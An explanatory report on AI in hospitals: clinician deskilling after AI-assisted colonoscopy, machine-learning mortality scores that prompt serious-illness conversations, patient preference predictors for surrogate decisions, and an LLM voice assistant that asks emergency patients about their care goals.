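Suppose patients gain 4.2 percentage points when the software is on, as at the Veterans Health Administration, and lose the full 6.0 points found in Poland when it is off. The average effect then stays positive until the software is off for about 41% of patients. If it is off for 2%, the average gain is still 4.0 points. These figures come from very different hospitals, so the calculation is only an illustration.

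A small average loss can still affect many people. The Veterans Health Administration performs about 240,000 colonoscopies a year and has decided to buy the software for all its facilities. If the software were off for 2% of those colonoscopies and the loss measured in Poland were real, endoscopists would find no adenomas in about 290 patients a year in whom they would once have found at least one. That is enough to make some unaided practice worthwhile if it works and requires few resources.

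The sum leaves out the errors the AI makes while it is on, which are probably a more common reason to need the skill. For example, endoscopists must search the bowel themselves to find a polyp that the software hasn't marked. A hospital should therefore ask how often the AI is unavailable or wrong, whether clinicians need the skill to catch its mistakes, and how fast the skill decays, which determines how often they must practise. The answers below are judgements for Mrs Pryce's hospital, not research findings.

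| Skill | When the AI is off or wrong | Needed to supervise it? | Likely decay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the bowel for polyps | Outages can wait, missed polyps can't | Yes, throughout the examination | Disputed, perhaps within months | Keep and check regularly |
| Examining a breathless patient's legs | The LLM has no finding unless someone looks | Yes | Slow if doctors do it daily | Keep in everyday work |
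| Choosing fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis | An error can kill within hours | Yes | Unknown | Keep and practise in simulation |
| Adding up a risk score by hand | A printed sheet is enough | No, other software can check the sum | Fast, but quick to relearn | Let it lapse and keep the sheet |

The decay column is the hardest to fill in. If the fall in the Polish study was a lapse of attention, a reminder to search carefully might reverse it within a day. But people can also forget procedures. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and could no longer do several routine tasks when they lost it. Relearning skills like these could take weeks, so a hospital should test them well before it needs them.

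### Scheduled practice and unaided tests

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend "AI-off practice", periods of routine work or simulation with the software disabled. They also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. In another letter in the same issue, Levartovsky and Kopylov propose AI-off sessions for trainees, structured assessments of competence, and teaching on flat polyps and early cancers. They warn that professional societies are basing their guidance on scarce evidence.

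*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. Neither article tests whether these measures preserve skills. Mori told Lenharo in June 2026 that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

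The colonoscopy studies offer indirect evidence about scheduled unaided work. The Polish endoscopists did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, far more than any hospital would schedule for practice, and their detection in those colonoscopies still fell. If AI caused the fall, unaided work alone did not prevent it. The Japanese endoscopists also worked in rooms with and without AI, and their unaided detection held up. Neither study had a group that used AI for every patient, so neither can show whether the unaided work helped. A trial could answer this by randomly assigning endoscopists to constant AI use or to AI with regular unaided sessions, then testing everyone without AI.

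Unaided sessions can also harm patients. If the software raises adenoma detection by 4.2 percentage points, switching it off would mean missing adenomas in about one more patient for every 24 colonoscopies. Simulation avoids this, and so does asking clinicians for their answer before showing them the AI's. Mrs Pryce's hospital already asks for the clinician's answer first with its diagnostic LLM, so its junior doctors practise forming their own opinion on every patient and still get the AI's advice.

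Periodic tests without AI are hard to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22% in one endoscopist's detection rate, a hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies before the fall and 800 after it. It could pool results across the unit, but that would hide an individual's decline. Recorded videos with known polyps are more practical for testing individuals, because the correct answers are already established and no patient goes without AI. The videos test only whether a doctor recognises what is on the screen, so a supervisor still has to watch some live examinations to see whether the doctor checks behind the folds of the colon.

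## Using mortality predictions to prompt conversations about serious illness

Talking to patients about dying is another skill that clinicians can lose, or never gain, by avoiding it. AI may help, because some hospitals use it to predict which patients are likely to die within months and to remind clinicians to talk to them. Clinicians who get these reminders record more serious-illness conversations. Researchers know much less about how good the conversations are, or whether clinicians sometimes rely on the prediction instead of having the conversation.

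### Why clinicians postpone the conversation

Clinicians delay conversations about serious illness partly because they overestimate how long their patients will live. *Development of Machine Learning Algorithms Incorporating Electronic Health Record Data* reports that cancer clinicians overestimate life expectancy for up to 70% of their patients. A doctor who thinks a patient has years left sees no urgency in discussing how the patient wants to die.

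Better predictions would not remove the other reasons clinicians put off conversations about serious illness. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) lists avoidance, lack of time, poor training and the fear of taking away hope. Affection for patients also makes these conversations harder. In *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)* (Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues, 2025), a hospital social worker describes how oncologists struggle to tell "a patient they love" that they have no more treatment to offer.

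Doctors and patients may also each be waiting for the other to start the conversation. Takvorian and colleagues cite research in which clinicians thought patients were unwilling to talk, and other research in which doctors were unwilling to start. In their own trial, 88% of the patients who answered a short questionnaire wanted to know "all the details" from their care team. Only about half of the patients answered, and they may have been more willing to talk than the rest.

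### What a good conversation contains

*Enhancing serious illness communication using artificial intelligence* (Chua, Ritchie and Bates, 2022) describes a conversation that moves from the patient's understanding of the illness to their hopes and worries, and then to a shared decision about care. Mrs Pryce's doctor might first ask what she knows about her heart failure and how much more she wants to know. The doctor would then explain what may happen and what nobody can predict, and give her time to be upset. If she says she most wants to stay at home, the doctor can recommend treatment that makes this likely and advise against treatment that doesn't. Her wishes may change as she gets sicker, so one conversation isn't enough.

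Conversations about serious illness seem to help patients emotionally. In an earlier randomised trial, giving clinicians a structured guide to these conversations reduced anxiety and depression among people with cancer. The trial did not show that patients received care closer to their wishes.

### From a prediction to a recorded conversation

A hospital that uses predictions to prompt these conversations has to set up five steps:

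1. Predict. A model uses data from the patient's record, such as blood results and diagnoses, to estimate the chance of death within a set period, often six months. These data contain little about symptoms or how well the patient can function. In *Development of Machine Learning Algorithms*, adding patients' own reports raised one model's performance from 0.82 to 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.
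2. Choose a threshold. The hospital decides how high the predicted risk must be before the software flags a patient.
3. Prompt the clinician. The reminder should arrive when the clinician can act on it, such as just before an appointment.
4. Hold the conversation. The clinician decides whether the moment is right and finds out what the patient wants.
5. Record it. Other staff need to find the patient's wishes quickly, perhaps at night in an emergency department.

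The software predicts a patient's risk of death and prompts the clinician, but it can't make a clinician with ten minutes and a full waiting room have the conversation.

### The University of Pennsylvania trial

*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known test of this procedure. The test took place at nine cancer clinics in 2019 and included 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. All the clinicians had already trained with a conversation guide.

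The researchers used a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic starts without the intervention and clinics then adopt it in random order. They combined the two smallest clinics, which left eight groups. After four weeks, two groups began receiving prompts, and two more joined every four weeks until all had them. This let the researchers compare each clinic with its own earlier results and with clinics not yet receiving prompts.

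Every Thursday, each clinician received an email with the number of conversations they had recorded in the past four weeks and a comparison with their colleagues. The email linked to a list of the patients with appointments the following week who had the highest predicted risk of dying within 180 days. The list had at most six patients, all with a risk of at least 10%. On the morning of each appointment, the clinician also got a text message. Clinicians could opt out of the text for any patient, and the system sent none if the patient had had a conversation in the previous two months.

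Clinicians recorded a conversation at 3.6% of visits by high-risk patients before the prompts and at 15.2% with them, an adjusted rise of 11.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 15.5). The total number of notes about future care rose by about as much, so clinicians were not simply moving existing notes into the template that the researchers counted. Some clinicians may still have started recording conversations that they would previously have held without writing them down.

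*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the results to 40 weeks and 20,506 patients.

| Outcome | Before the prompts | With the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by high-risk patients with a recorded conversation | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Visits by other patients with a recorded conversation | 0.9% | 3.0% |
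| Patients who died and had a recorded conversation | 19.5% | 31.4% |
| Cancer drug treatment in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Enrolled in a hospice before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| Died in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |

The increase in conversations lasted, but most patients who might have needed one still had none on record. Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Medical Xpress (2023) that "still less than half of patients had a conversation". The percentages for visits look especially low partly because a patient can make several visits but need only one conversation. In Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations*, Parikh says that a small number of physicians accounted for most of the increase, while others doubted the model because it had flagged patients they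 did not consider high-risk.

The fall in cancer treatment near death is less certain than the rise in conversations. Only 24 of the 231 patients who died before their clinic had prompts received such treatment. By a rough calculation, the unadjusted difference of 2.9 percentage points has a margin of error of about four points. The difference was much larger, and statistically significant, after the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the time period. Among flagged patients alone, the adjusted difference was not quite significant (*P* = 0.06). The other three outcomes in the last rows of the table did not change significantly.

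Less treatment near death is also an imperfect sign of better care. In the trial by Takvorian and colleagues, 62% of the patients who answered the questionnaire were willing to go through "everything" for a chance to live longer. Some of them may have wanted chemotherapy in the last two weeks of life. Manz and colleagues did not measure whether patients' treatment matched their wishes or how patients felt after the conversations.

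### Whether the prediction or the reminder does the work

The trial tested the model, the list, the emails and the texts together. Clinics still waiting for the prompts already received weekly emails comparing clinicians, so these comparisons probably explain less of the increase than the list and the texts do.

Knowing a patient's prognosis may not be enough to make clinicians discuss future care. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, showed 51 oncologists three vignettes of patients with advanced lung cancer, first without and then with a prediction from a hypothetical algorithm. The share of life-expectancy estimates close to the benchmark rose from 55% to 76%, but the oncologists changed their answer about whether to discuss future care in only 1.3% of cases. Before seeing the prediction,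 they had already recommended the discussion in 82% of cases, and in 98% for the patient with the worst prognosis, which left little room for improvement. In practice, oncologists hold these discussions far less often, so many clinicians may need a reminder on the day of the visit, or more time, rather than a better estimate.

A newer trial at five cancer clinics based its reminders on the start of a treatment associated with a poor prognosis, not on a machine-learning score, according to HealthDay's *Patient Clinician Directed Nudges Increase Rates of Serious Illness Conversations* (2026). EMJ's *‘Nudges’ Foster End-of-Life Conversations in Cancer* reports that after 60 days, clinicians had recorded conversations with 10.7% of patients when nobody received a reminder, 10.6% when only the patient was sent a letter and questionnaire, 16.7% when only the clinician got an email the day before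 the visit, and 17.3% when both were reminded.

A hospital without a mortality model could therefore start with a simple rule like this. The trial did not compare the rule with a model, so it can't show which finds more of the patients who need a conversation about serious illness.

### Attempts to go beyond the first prompts

Takvorian and colleagues tested whether two additions would improve the Pennsylvania system. Their trial followed 4,450 flagged patients, and all the clinicians received text reminders. When clinicians got only the texts, 11.2% of patients had a recorded conversation within six months. Adding either comparisons with colleagues or a questionnaire for patients gave 11.5%. Adding both gave 14.1%, a gain that was barely statistically significant. In every group, more than 80% of patients still had no recorded conversation, and the additions did not significantly change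 referrals to palliative care or the use of aggressive treatment near death. The researchers suggest that reminders may have reached their limit.

Prompts have also been only partly successful in hospital wards. In *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning*, Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians caring for 314 patients at high risk of death to receive either an email and a page about those patients or no alert. Physicians who got the alerts recorded a conversation with 34.7% of their patients, compared with 19.6% for the others. But when the researchers counted conversations recorded by any clinician, the figures were 52.8% and 42.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The alerted physicians may have held some conversations that a colleague would otherwise have held. The trial was also too small to rule out a real ten-point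 gain.

Prompts of all kinds seem to lead to more recorded discussions, though the effect is probably smaller than the overall average suggests. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026) reviewed 51 studies, many of which did not involve AI. Prompts multiplied the odds of a recorded discussion by 3.3 overall and by 2.2 in randomised trials. The reviewers judged none of the randomised trials to be at low risk of bias.

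### Why a score is not a verdict

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will die within six months. The model has a sensitivity of 50%, so it flags 50 of those 100. Its specificity is 95%, so it leaves 855 of the other 900 unflagged and wrongly flags 45.

| | Die within six months | Live longer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 855 | 905 |
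| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The chance that a flagged patient dies within six months is

50 ÷ 95 ≈ 53%.

Doctors would be wrong about 45 of the 95 flagged patients if they told them all that they had less than six months to live. Telling the other 905 that there was no hurry would be wrong for 50 patients, half of all those who would die in that time. A flagged patient's risk of dying within six months is still almost ten times that of an unflagged one (5.5%), so the flag is a good reason to start a conversation.

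As with the sepsis alerts, a flag is less likely to be correct where the outcome is rarer. In an emergency department where 20 of every 1,000 patients would die within six months, only 17% of the patients the model flagged would die in that time.

The hospital can lower the threshold to miss fewer deaths, but staff must then hold more conversations. Suppose a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 70% and reduces specificity to 85%. The model now flags 205 patients, of whom 70 will die and 135 won't. Staff would hold 110 extra conversations to reach 20 more dying patients. If each conversation takes half an hour, that is 55 extra hours of work. The conversations can also help patients who live longer, since they too may want to discuss their wishes or choose a surrogate. However, a threshold low enough for starting a conversation would be far too low for withdrawing treatment.

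The Pennsylvania results resemble the example. By the end of the 40 weeks, 795 of the 2,261 high-risk patients (35%) had died. Another 622 patients whom the model had not classed as high-risk also died, making up 44% of all deaths. A patient who only just met the 10% threshold had about a 90% chance of surviving the next six months.

If a similar model flags Mrs Pryce, her doctor learns that she belongs to a group in which many people die soon. The doctor still doesn't know whether she will be one of them, whether she wants to hear a number, or what she would do with the time she has left. Telling her "the computer gives you six months" would be misleading, because the estimate is uncertain and she could die sooner or live longer.

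### What clinicians expect from the scores

Clinicians who have not yet used these tools see both benefits and risks in them. Petersson, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department*, interviewed 18 physicians, nurses and managers about a Swedish tool that predicts death within 30 days. One interviewee said that with a prediction they might "dare to say the difficult things", and thought it could help younger colleagues even more. The same person worried that patients might think the hospital wanted to save money or obtain organs.

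Another interviewee compared the prediction to "giving the patient a death sentence" and imagined staff deciding not to bother with treatment. Yet the same person hoped a flag would remind staff to relieve pain and anxiety when a cure was unlikely. A third feared that staff would simply send the patient home. Some doubted that a crowded emergency department had the resources to act on the information.

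In *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation* (Postill, Dent and colleagues, 2025), 18 Canadian trainees considered a hypothetical tool that could accurately predict how many weeks a patient had left. One said that without enough information about a patient's prognosis, "I shy away from saying anything". Several thought a firm estimate would help them begin the conversation. But much of the confidence they expected depended on a certainty that no real model offers, and a tool that is wrong about almost half of the patients it flags might give them less confidence. Other trainees pointed out that supporting a patient involves much more than predicting survival, and that some patients would not want to know their prognosis.

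The 19 cancer clinicians whom Krishnamurthy and colleagues interviewed in New York were similarly divided. One oncologist thought a score could be "a reality check for the physician" who was too optimistic. Others warned against relying on it too much or causing distress, and one did not want to "disturb the peace" that some patients reach as they grow weaker. A social worker gave a good reason not to withhold estimates from everyone. Many of the social worker's Chinese immigrant patients asked how long they had, because they wanted to prepare their funerals and speak to relatives. An estimate could help these patients discuss their values.

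All three groups described what they thought they would do. Their answers give reasons why a score might help or harm a conversation, but they aren't evidence of how often either happens.

### Whether a score crowds out the conversation

None of these studies measured displacement, meaning whether a score made conversations shorter, later or less focused on the patient's values. The trials counted records of conversations. But researchers have indirect evidence about three ways displacement could happen.

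A clinician might let the number replace questions about what the patient wants. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022), clinicians gave more weight to a prognostic algorithm than to a clinician from another profession. So Mrs Pryce's doctor may discount the view of a nurse who has spent a week with her and disagrees with the score. But the trial was about estimating survival, and a doctor can trust an estimate and still ask good questions. The Pennsylvania system may have reduced the risk of the number replacing those questions by presenting the flagged patients as people who might benefit from a conversation. Manz and colleagues do not mention a risk percentage among the details on the list.

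Clinicians might also treat a low score as a reason to delay a conversation. *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization* found that some patients' predicted risk rose only close to death, and that these patients were less likely to receive the end-of-life care that guidelines recommend. A clinician who waited for these patients' scores to rise would start the conversation too late. In the Pennsylvania trial, though, conversations with unflagged patients also became more common. The weekly emails counted conversations with all patients, which may have encouraged clinicians to consider unflagged patients too.

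*Equity in Using Artificial Intelligence Mortality Predictions to Target Goals of Care*, by Piscitello, Schell and Schenker, provides the closest evidence of harm to patients outside such a system. Their hospital used AI scores to decide where to encourage these conversations, but many patients had too little data for a score. They compared 3,643 patients with high scores and 10,067 with none. Among similarly ill patients, those with high scores had about twice the odds of a recorded conversation as those without scores. The patients without scores were more often non-white (29% compared with 13%) and more often on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes (22% compared with 9%).

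This gap may have opened because staff held extra conversations with high-scoring patients and as many as before with everyone else, or because they took time from the patients without scores. The study had no earlier period for comparison, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. It also concerned missing scores, and clinicians may treat a low score differently from a missing one.

Finally, a hospital might count a documented conversation whatever its quality. A clinician whose weekly email shows few documented conversations can raise the number by filling in a template after two hurried questions. *Time of Clinic Appointment and Serious Illness Communication in Oncology*, which reanalyses the Pennsylvania data, notes that nobody made audio recordings of the conversations. Only two of the 51 studies that Poco and colleagues reviewed measured the quality of communication. Both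 found that it improved, which is some evidence against the worry that quality suffers, but two studies can't settle the question for mortality scores.

Researchers could measure displacement by randomly assigning clinicians to receive the same reminder with or without the score. With patients' consent, they would record the conversations and ask raters who didn't know which group the clinician was in whether the clinician had explored the patient's hopes, fears and priorities. They would need about 385 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share that explored these topics. If clinicians held a conversation at 15% of flagged visits, the study would need about 5,100 flagged visits, nearly as many as high-risk patients made during the 40 weeks of the Pennsylvania trial. To find out whether low scores delay conversations, they would also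 have to show some clinicians the scores of unflagged patients and count how many of those patients died before anyone had asked what they wanted.

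## Letting AI predict a patient's wishes or hold the conversation

A mortality score leaves the conversation to the clinician, but other tools take over part of it. A preference predictor estimates what a patient who can no longer speak would have chosen. A conversational system asks a patient about their wishes or suggests what a clinician could say. Preference predictors have so far appeared only in research papers, but emergency patients have already talked to an AI system about what matters to them if time becomes short.

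### How a preference predictor would work

Suppose the clot leaves Mrs Pryce unconscious on a ventilator, and the team must decide whether to attempt resuscitation if her heart stops. She never recorded her wishes in an advance directive. Her daughter, as her surrogate, is supposed to choose what her mother would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment.

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a predictor to help with this. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public which treatments they would want in various imagined situations, and record each person's age, gender, insurance status and similar details. An algorithm would learn which details go with which choices, then estimate how likely a woman like Mrs Pryce would be to want resuscitation. The doctors and her daughter would weigh the estimate alongside everything else they knew. Some versions of the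 proposal would have the predictor take over parts of the surrogate's role.

Critics replied that a correct guess about women in their eighties does not respect Mrs Pryce's own reasons. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues responded with a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They would fine-tune an LLM, that is, train an existing model further on a smaller set of text by or about the patient, such as health records, questionnaires about treatment, emails, blog posts and social media activity. Developers could give the medical material more weight by repeating it more often during training. Ideally the patient would have given permission beforehand, and otherwise the surrogate would decide.

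The personalised predictor would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how they would want the decision made (for example, how much say the family should have), and how strong and certain those preferences were. It could also give reasons, such as an old email in which the patient described a friend's father after his stroke and said they would never want to live like that. The family could then judge how much the email should count.

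### How often surrogates guess correctly

Researchers usually test surrogates while the patient can still answer. The patient says which treatments they would want in imagined scenarios, and the surrogate separately predicts the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life.

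Surrogates correctly predicted patients' wishes 68% of the time, and those chosen by patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, reports a median agreement of 71% between surrogates and patients, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

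Some of these errors come from surrogates' own values. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports that surrogates' assumptions about life with dementia seem to affect whether they recommend life-sustaining treatment. Other errors occur because surrogates are not trying to predict the patient's choice. In one study, 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

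Evidence is mixed on whether families guess a patient's wishes more accurately after discussing them. The review that reported 68% accuracy found no significant improvement from earlier discussions. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which such talks only made surrogates less likely to answer that they didn't know. Two small studies from the 1990s, with 50 and 60 pairs, did find higher accuracy, one among surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient and the other among those who had listened to the patient talk about their values.

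Deciding is also hard on families. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* describes a high risk of lasting anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress among surrogates of intensive care patients, and says decisions about life support are especially distressing. *Families' Experiences of Surrogate Decision-Making and Challenges of Shared Decision-Making* reports that 50% to 70% of surrogates have a poor understanding of the treatment. It also cites studies in which surrogates reported less conflict over the decision if the patient had shared their wishes beforehand. An earlier conversation may therefore spare Mrs Pryce's daughter some distress, even if it doesn't help her predict her mother's wishes more accurately.

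### What a 70% accurate predictor could add

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working machine-learning predictor of patients' preferences. Its developers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in a health record, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

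That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people wanted resuscitation. If, for example, 65% did, a rule that answered "yes" for everyone would be right 65% of the time without using any information about the patient.

A predictor with this accuracy would also do little to settle a disagreement with the family. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question, surrogates are right 68% of the time, the predictor is right 70.6% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the results would be as follows.

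| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate right | 480 | 200 |
| Surrogate wrong | 226 | 94 |

The surrogate and the predictor agree in 574 cases and are right in 480 of them (84%), so agreement is fairly reassuring. In the other 426 cases they disagree, and the predictor is right only 53% of the time. If the predictor contradicted Mrs Pryce's daughter, the team would have almost no reason to prefer its answer to hers. In practice, both would probably be wrong about the same unusual patients, which would make agreement less reassuring than 84% suggests.

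Overall accuracy also treats both kinds of error as equal. Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a researcher at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, argues that they are not. In *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025), wrongly withholding life-sustaining treatment counts as the graver error because nobody can reverse it, whereas clinicians or relatives can still review a decision to treat. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that the patient would refuse resuscitation, and suppose that withholding it from someone who wanted it is *k* times as bad as giving it to someone who didn't. Withholding then does less expected harm only if

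(1 − *p*) × *k* < *p*, or *p* > *k* ÷ (*k* + 1).

If the first error is three times as bad, the team needs to be more than 75% sure that the patient would refuse. If it is nine times as bad, they need to be more than 90% sure. A predictor would therefore have to be reliable when it gives high probabilities, which an average accuracy of 70.6% doesn't establish. People also differ on *k*. Some dread a prolonged death on machines more than an early one, so the team would also need to find out what threshold is right for Mrs Pryce.

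### Checking a prediction when the patient can't answer

Developers have to decide what counts as a correct answer before they can check a predictor. A team planning a resuscitation predictor at a university hospital describes on a BMJ blog how quickly this became difficult. They could train it to predict either the resuscitation instruction on a patient's record or the one the patient would have wanted, and these can differ.

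Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough defence of the personalised predictor in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They say the predictor should identify the treatment that fits a person's deeper values, even where the person would have chosen otherwise. Their example is a patient who would have refused a drip only because of a morbid fear of needles. This is a sensible aim for care, but it makes the predictor harder to check, because the usual test compares predictions with what people say they would choose.

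Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can fully verify a prediction of what an incapacitated patient would want. The patient can't be asked, and there may be no record of their views. If treatment stops and the patient dies, nobody can ask them later. Even patients who recover may have changed their minds because of the illness. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives' guesses have the same problem, so researchers should compare the two methods on the same imagined scenarios. Researchers could also study people close to losing capacity, and compare the predictions with what those people say shortly beforehand and after any recovery.

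This answers the objection that predictors, unlike other ways of judging a patient's wishes, can't be checked. But healthy people's answers to a survey can differ from the choices of someone who is dying, so a predictor's good results on the survey could give families more confidence than the evidence warrants.

Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built an LLM-based simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's answers to a social survey about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical choices would far exceed that of most surrogates. But the study measured its 85% relative to people's own consistency. If people repeat 80% of their answers (an assumed figure), the simulations would match 68% of people's answers (0.85 × 80%), which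 is how often surrogates are right.

### Old data and wishes that change

A system makes what Ahmad calls the "frozen self" error when it presents a patient's outdated values as current. Someone who wanted every possible treatment at 75 may want only comfort at 82. Social media adds another problem, because people often post a flattering version of their lives.

Earp and colleagues reply that advance directives may be many years old and that relatives also rely on memories of past conversations. A predictor could include data from the weeks before the patient fell ill, when relatives may not have been in touch with them. Patients could also exclude sources such as social media in advance.

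Newer data would help with values that have changed, but it would not correct a patient's mistaken expectations. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person whose posts consistently say that they would rather die than live with a serious spinal cord injury. Many people with such injuries find their lives better than they had expected. A perfect predictor would reproduce the mistake, as would an advance directive or a daughter who remembered exactly what her mother had said. If the patient can still talk, a doctor can describe how others have adapted and ask whether that changes anything.

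### Relief or pressure for families

One of Earp and colleagues' main arguments is that a prediction based on the patient's own words might comfort relatives who feel solely responsible for a death. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues doubt this. They imagine a woman whose children believe that dialysis won't help her, while the predictor favours dialysis based on Facebook posts from three years ago. The children would then have to argue against what appear to be their mother's own wishes. Clinicians may also feel bound by the prediction, because US courts have ranked a patient's likely wishes above other people's view of the patient's best interests.

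In reply, Earp and colleagues say that families should be free to ignore the predictor unless the patient is known to have wanted it, and that people must remain responsible for the decision. They think disagreement with the predictor could help relatives notice that their own needs or finances are influencing them, but concede that it could also add to the stress. A reviewer objected that families may feel pressure to use even an optional tool. Earp and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose small, controlled studies to measure such pressure before any wider use.

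Surrogates like the idea on certain conditions. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for someone else, though none had faced such a tool in a crisis. Of the 26, 21 supported using a predictor. They wanted to control how clinicians used it, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care or that it would be biased against minority groups.

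### What would be lost if nobody asked

Several critics think the effort put into predicting patients' wishes would be better spent on asking patients while they can still answer. Mertes, for example, argues that advance directives would be a simpler and more efficient tool. Others argue that nothing can replace the human process of talking with patients in advance, and that a predictor should encourage these conversations.

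Earp and colleagues answer that hospitals have promoted advance care planning for decades, but most people still have no advance directive. They also cite a review that found no evidence that planning affects end-of-life decisions or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. If so, it is reasonable to look for something to add to planning.

However, that evidence concerns how planning affects later treatment, and a conversation can matter for other reasons. When Mrs Pryce tells her daughter what she fears, the daughter can ask what she means, disagree, or apologise for something. An accuracy score would not measure any of this. The practical danger is that doctors and families who expect a prediction later will feel less need to talk now, though no study has tested this.

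Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that would reduce the danger. The predictor would draft an advance directive while the patient was still well, and the patient would correct it, perhaps with the family present. A wrong prediction would then start a discussion. The objection about lost conversations is weakest for patients with no relatives or friends to speak for them, but these patients also have nobody to challenge a bad prediction.

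In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the dispute by proposing a different use for predictors. When nobody knows what a patient would have wanted, as often happens in intensive care, clinicians decide according to the patient's best interests. They argue that predictors could make these decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, even if it is wrong to use impersonal data to speak for someone. They call this use a "safe harbour" where developers could settle the technical questions.

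The argument is strongest for unknown patients with no family, for whom the alternative is a stranger's guess. Families may resist it. In the interviews, the five surrogates who rejected predictors did so because they based decisions on the patient's best interests and saw no use in predicting the patient's choice. Best-interest decisions are also no easier to check, since there is no recorded answer to compare them with.

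### Where the pilots stand

No hospital was using a preference predictor in routine care by October 2025, 18 years after the first proposal, according to *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025). Ahmad, writing in the same month, also found none in clinical practice. Ahmad says that these systems should only advise, with clinicians and an ethics committee reviewing their recommendations, and that hospitals should not use them at all if the evidence turns out to be unfavorable. Earp and colleagues were still working on their own prototype in early 2026.

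Ferrario and colleagues blame the delay on developers building elaborate copies of advance directives, rather than on the ethical objections or the technology. Advance directives give a few general preferences and leave out the setting, the time available and the people involved. After a severe brain injury, for example, a family faces a series of decisions over days as the prognosis becomes clearer, and a single "no resuscitation" instruction settles few of them. Ferrario's group recommends designing a predictor around one such setting. This seems better than waiting for higher accuracy, though it would mean collecting new data for each setting.

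### An AI system that asks the questions

AI can also speak to the patient directly. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant, ED GOAL-AI. According to the paper, only 37% of seriously ill older adults say a physician has ever had a serious-illness conversation with them, and these conversations come an average of 33 days before death. Emergency departments see many such patients but have little time for them.

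The assistant runs on a tablet and asks five questions:

- What does a good day look like for you?
- What do you understand about your medical problems?
- What matters most to you in your future care?
- Have you talked to the people closest to you about the care you would accept if you got sicker?
- What would be most important to you if time became short?

Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a small LLM on 500 artificial conversations generated from transcripts of real ones, and ran it on local hardware to keep the recordings private. The model can ask up to two follow-up questions after a vague answer. They instructed it never to discuss diagnosis, prognosis or treatment, and to refer medical questions to clinicians.

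Fifty-five emergency patients, whose average age was 74, tried the assistant while a researcher stayed in the room to deal with technical problems. Forty-nine finished the conversation, which took four and a half minutes on average, and 46 found the assistant acceptable. Patients rated how well they felt heard and understood at 4.25 out of 5 for the assistant and 4.49 for their doctors. The difference was not statistically significant, but a rough calculation suggests the true gap could be as large as half a point.

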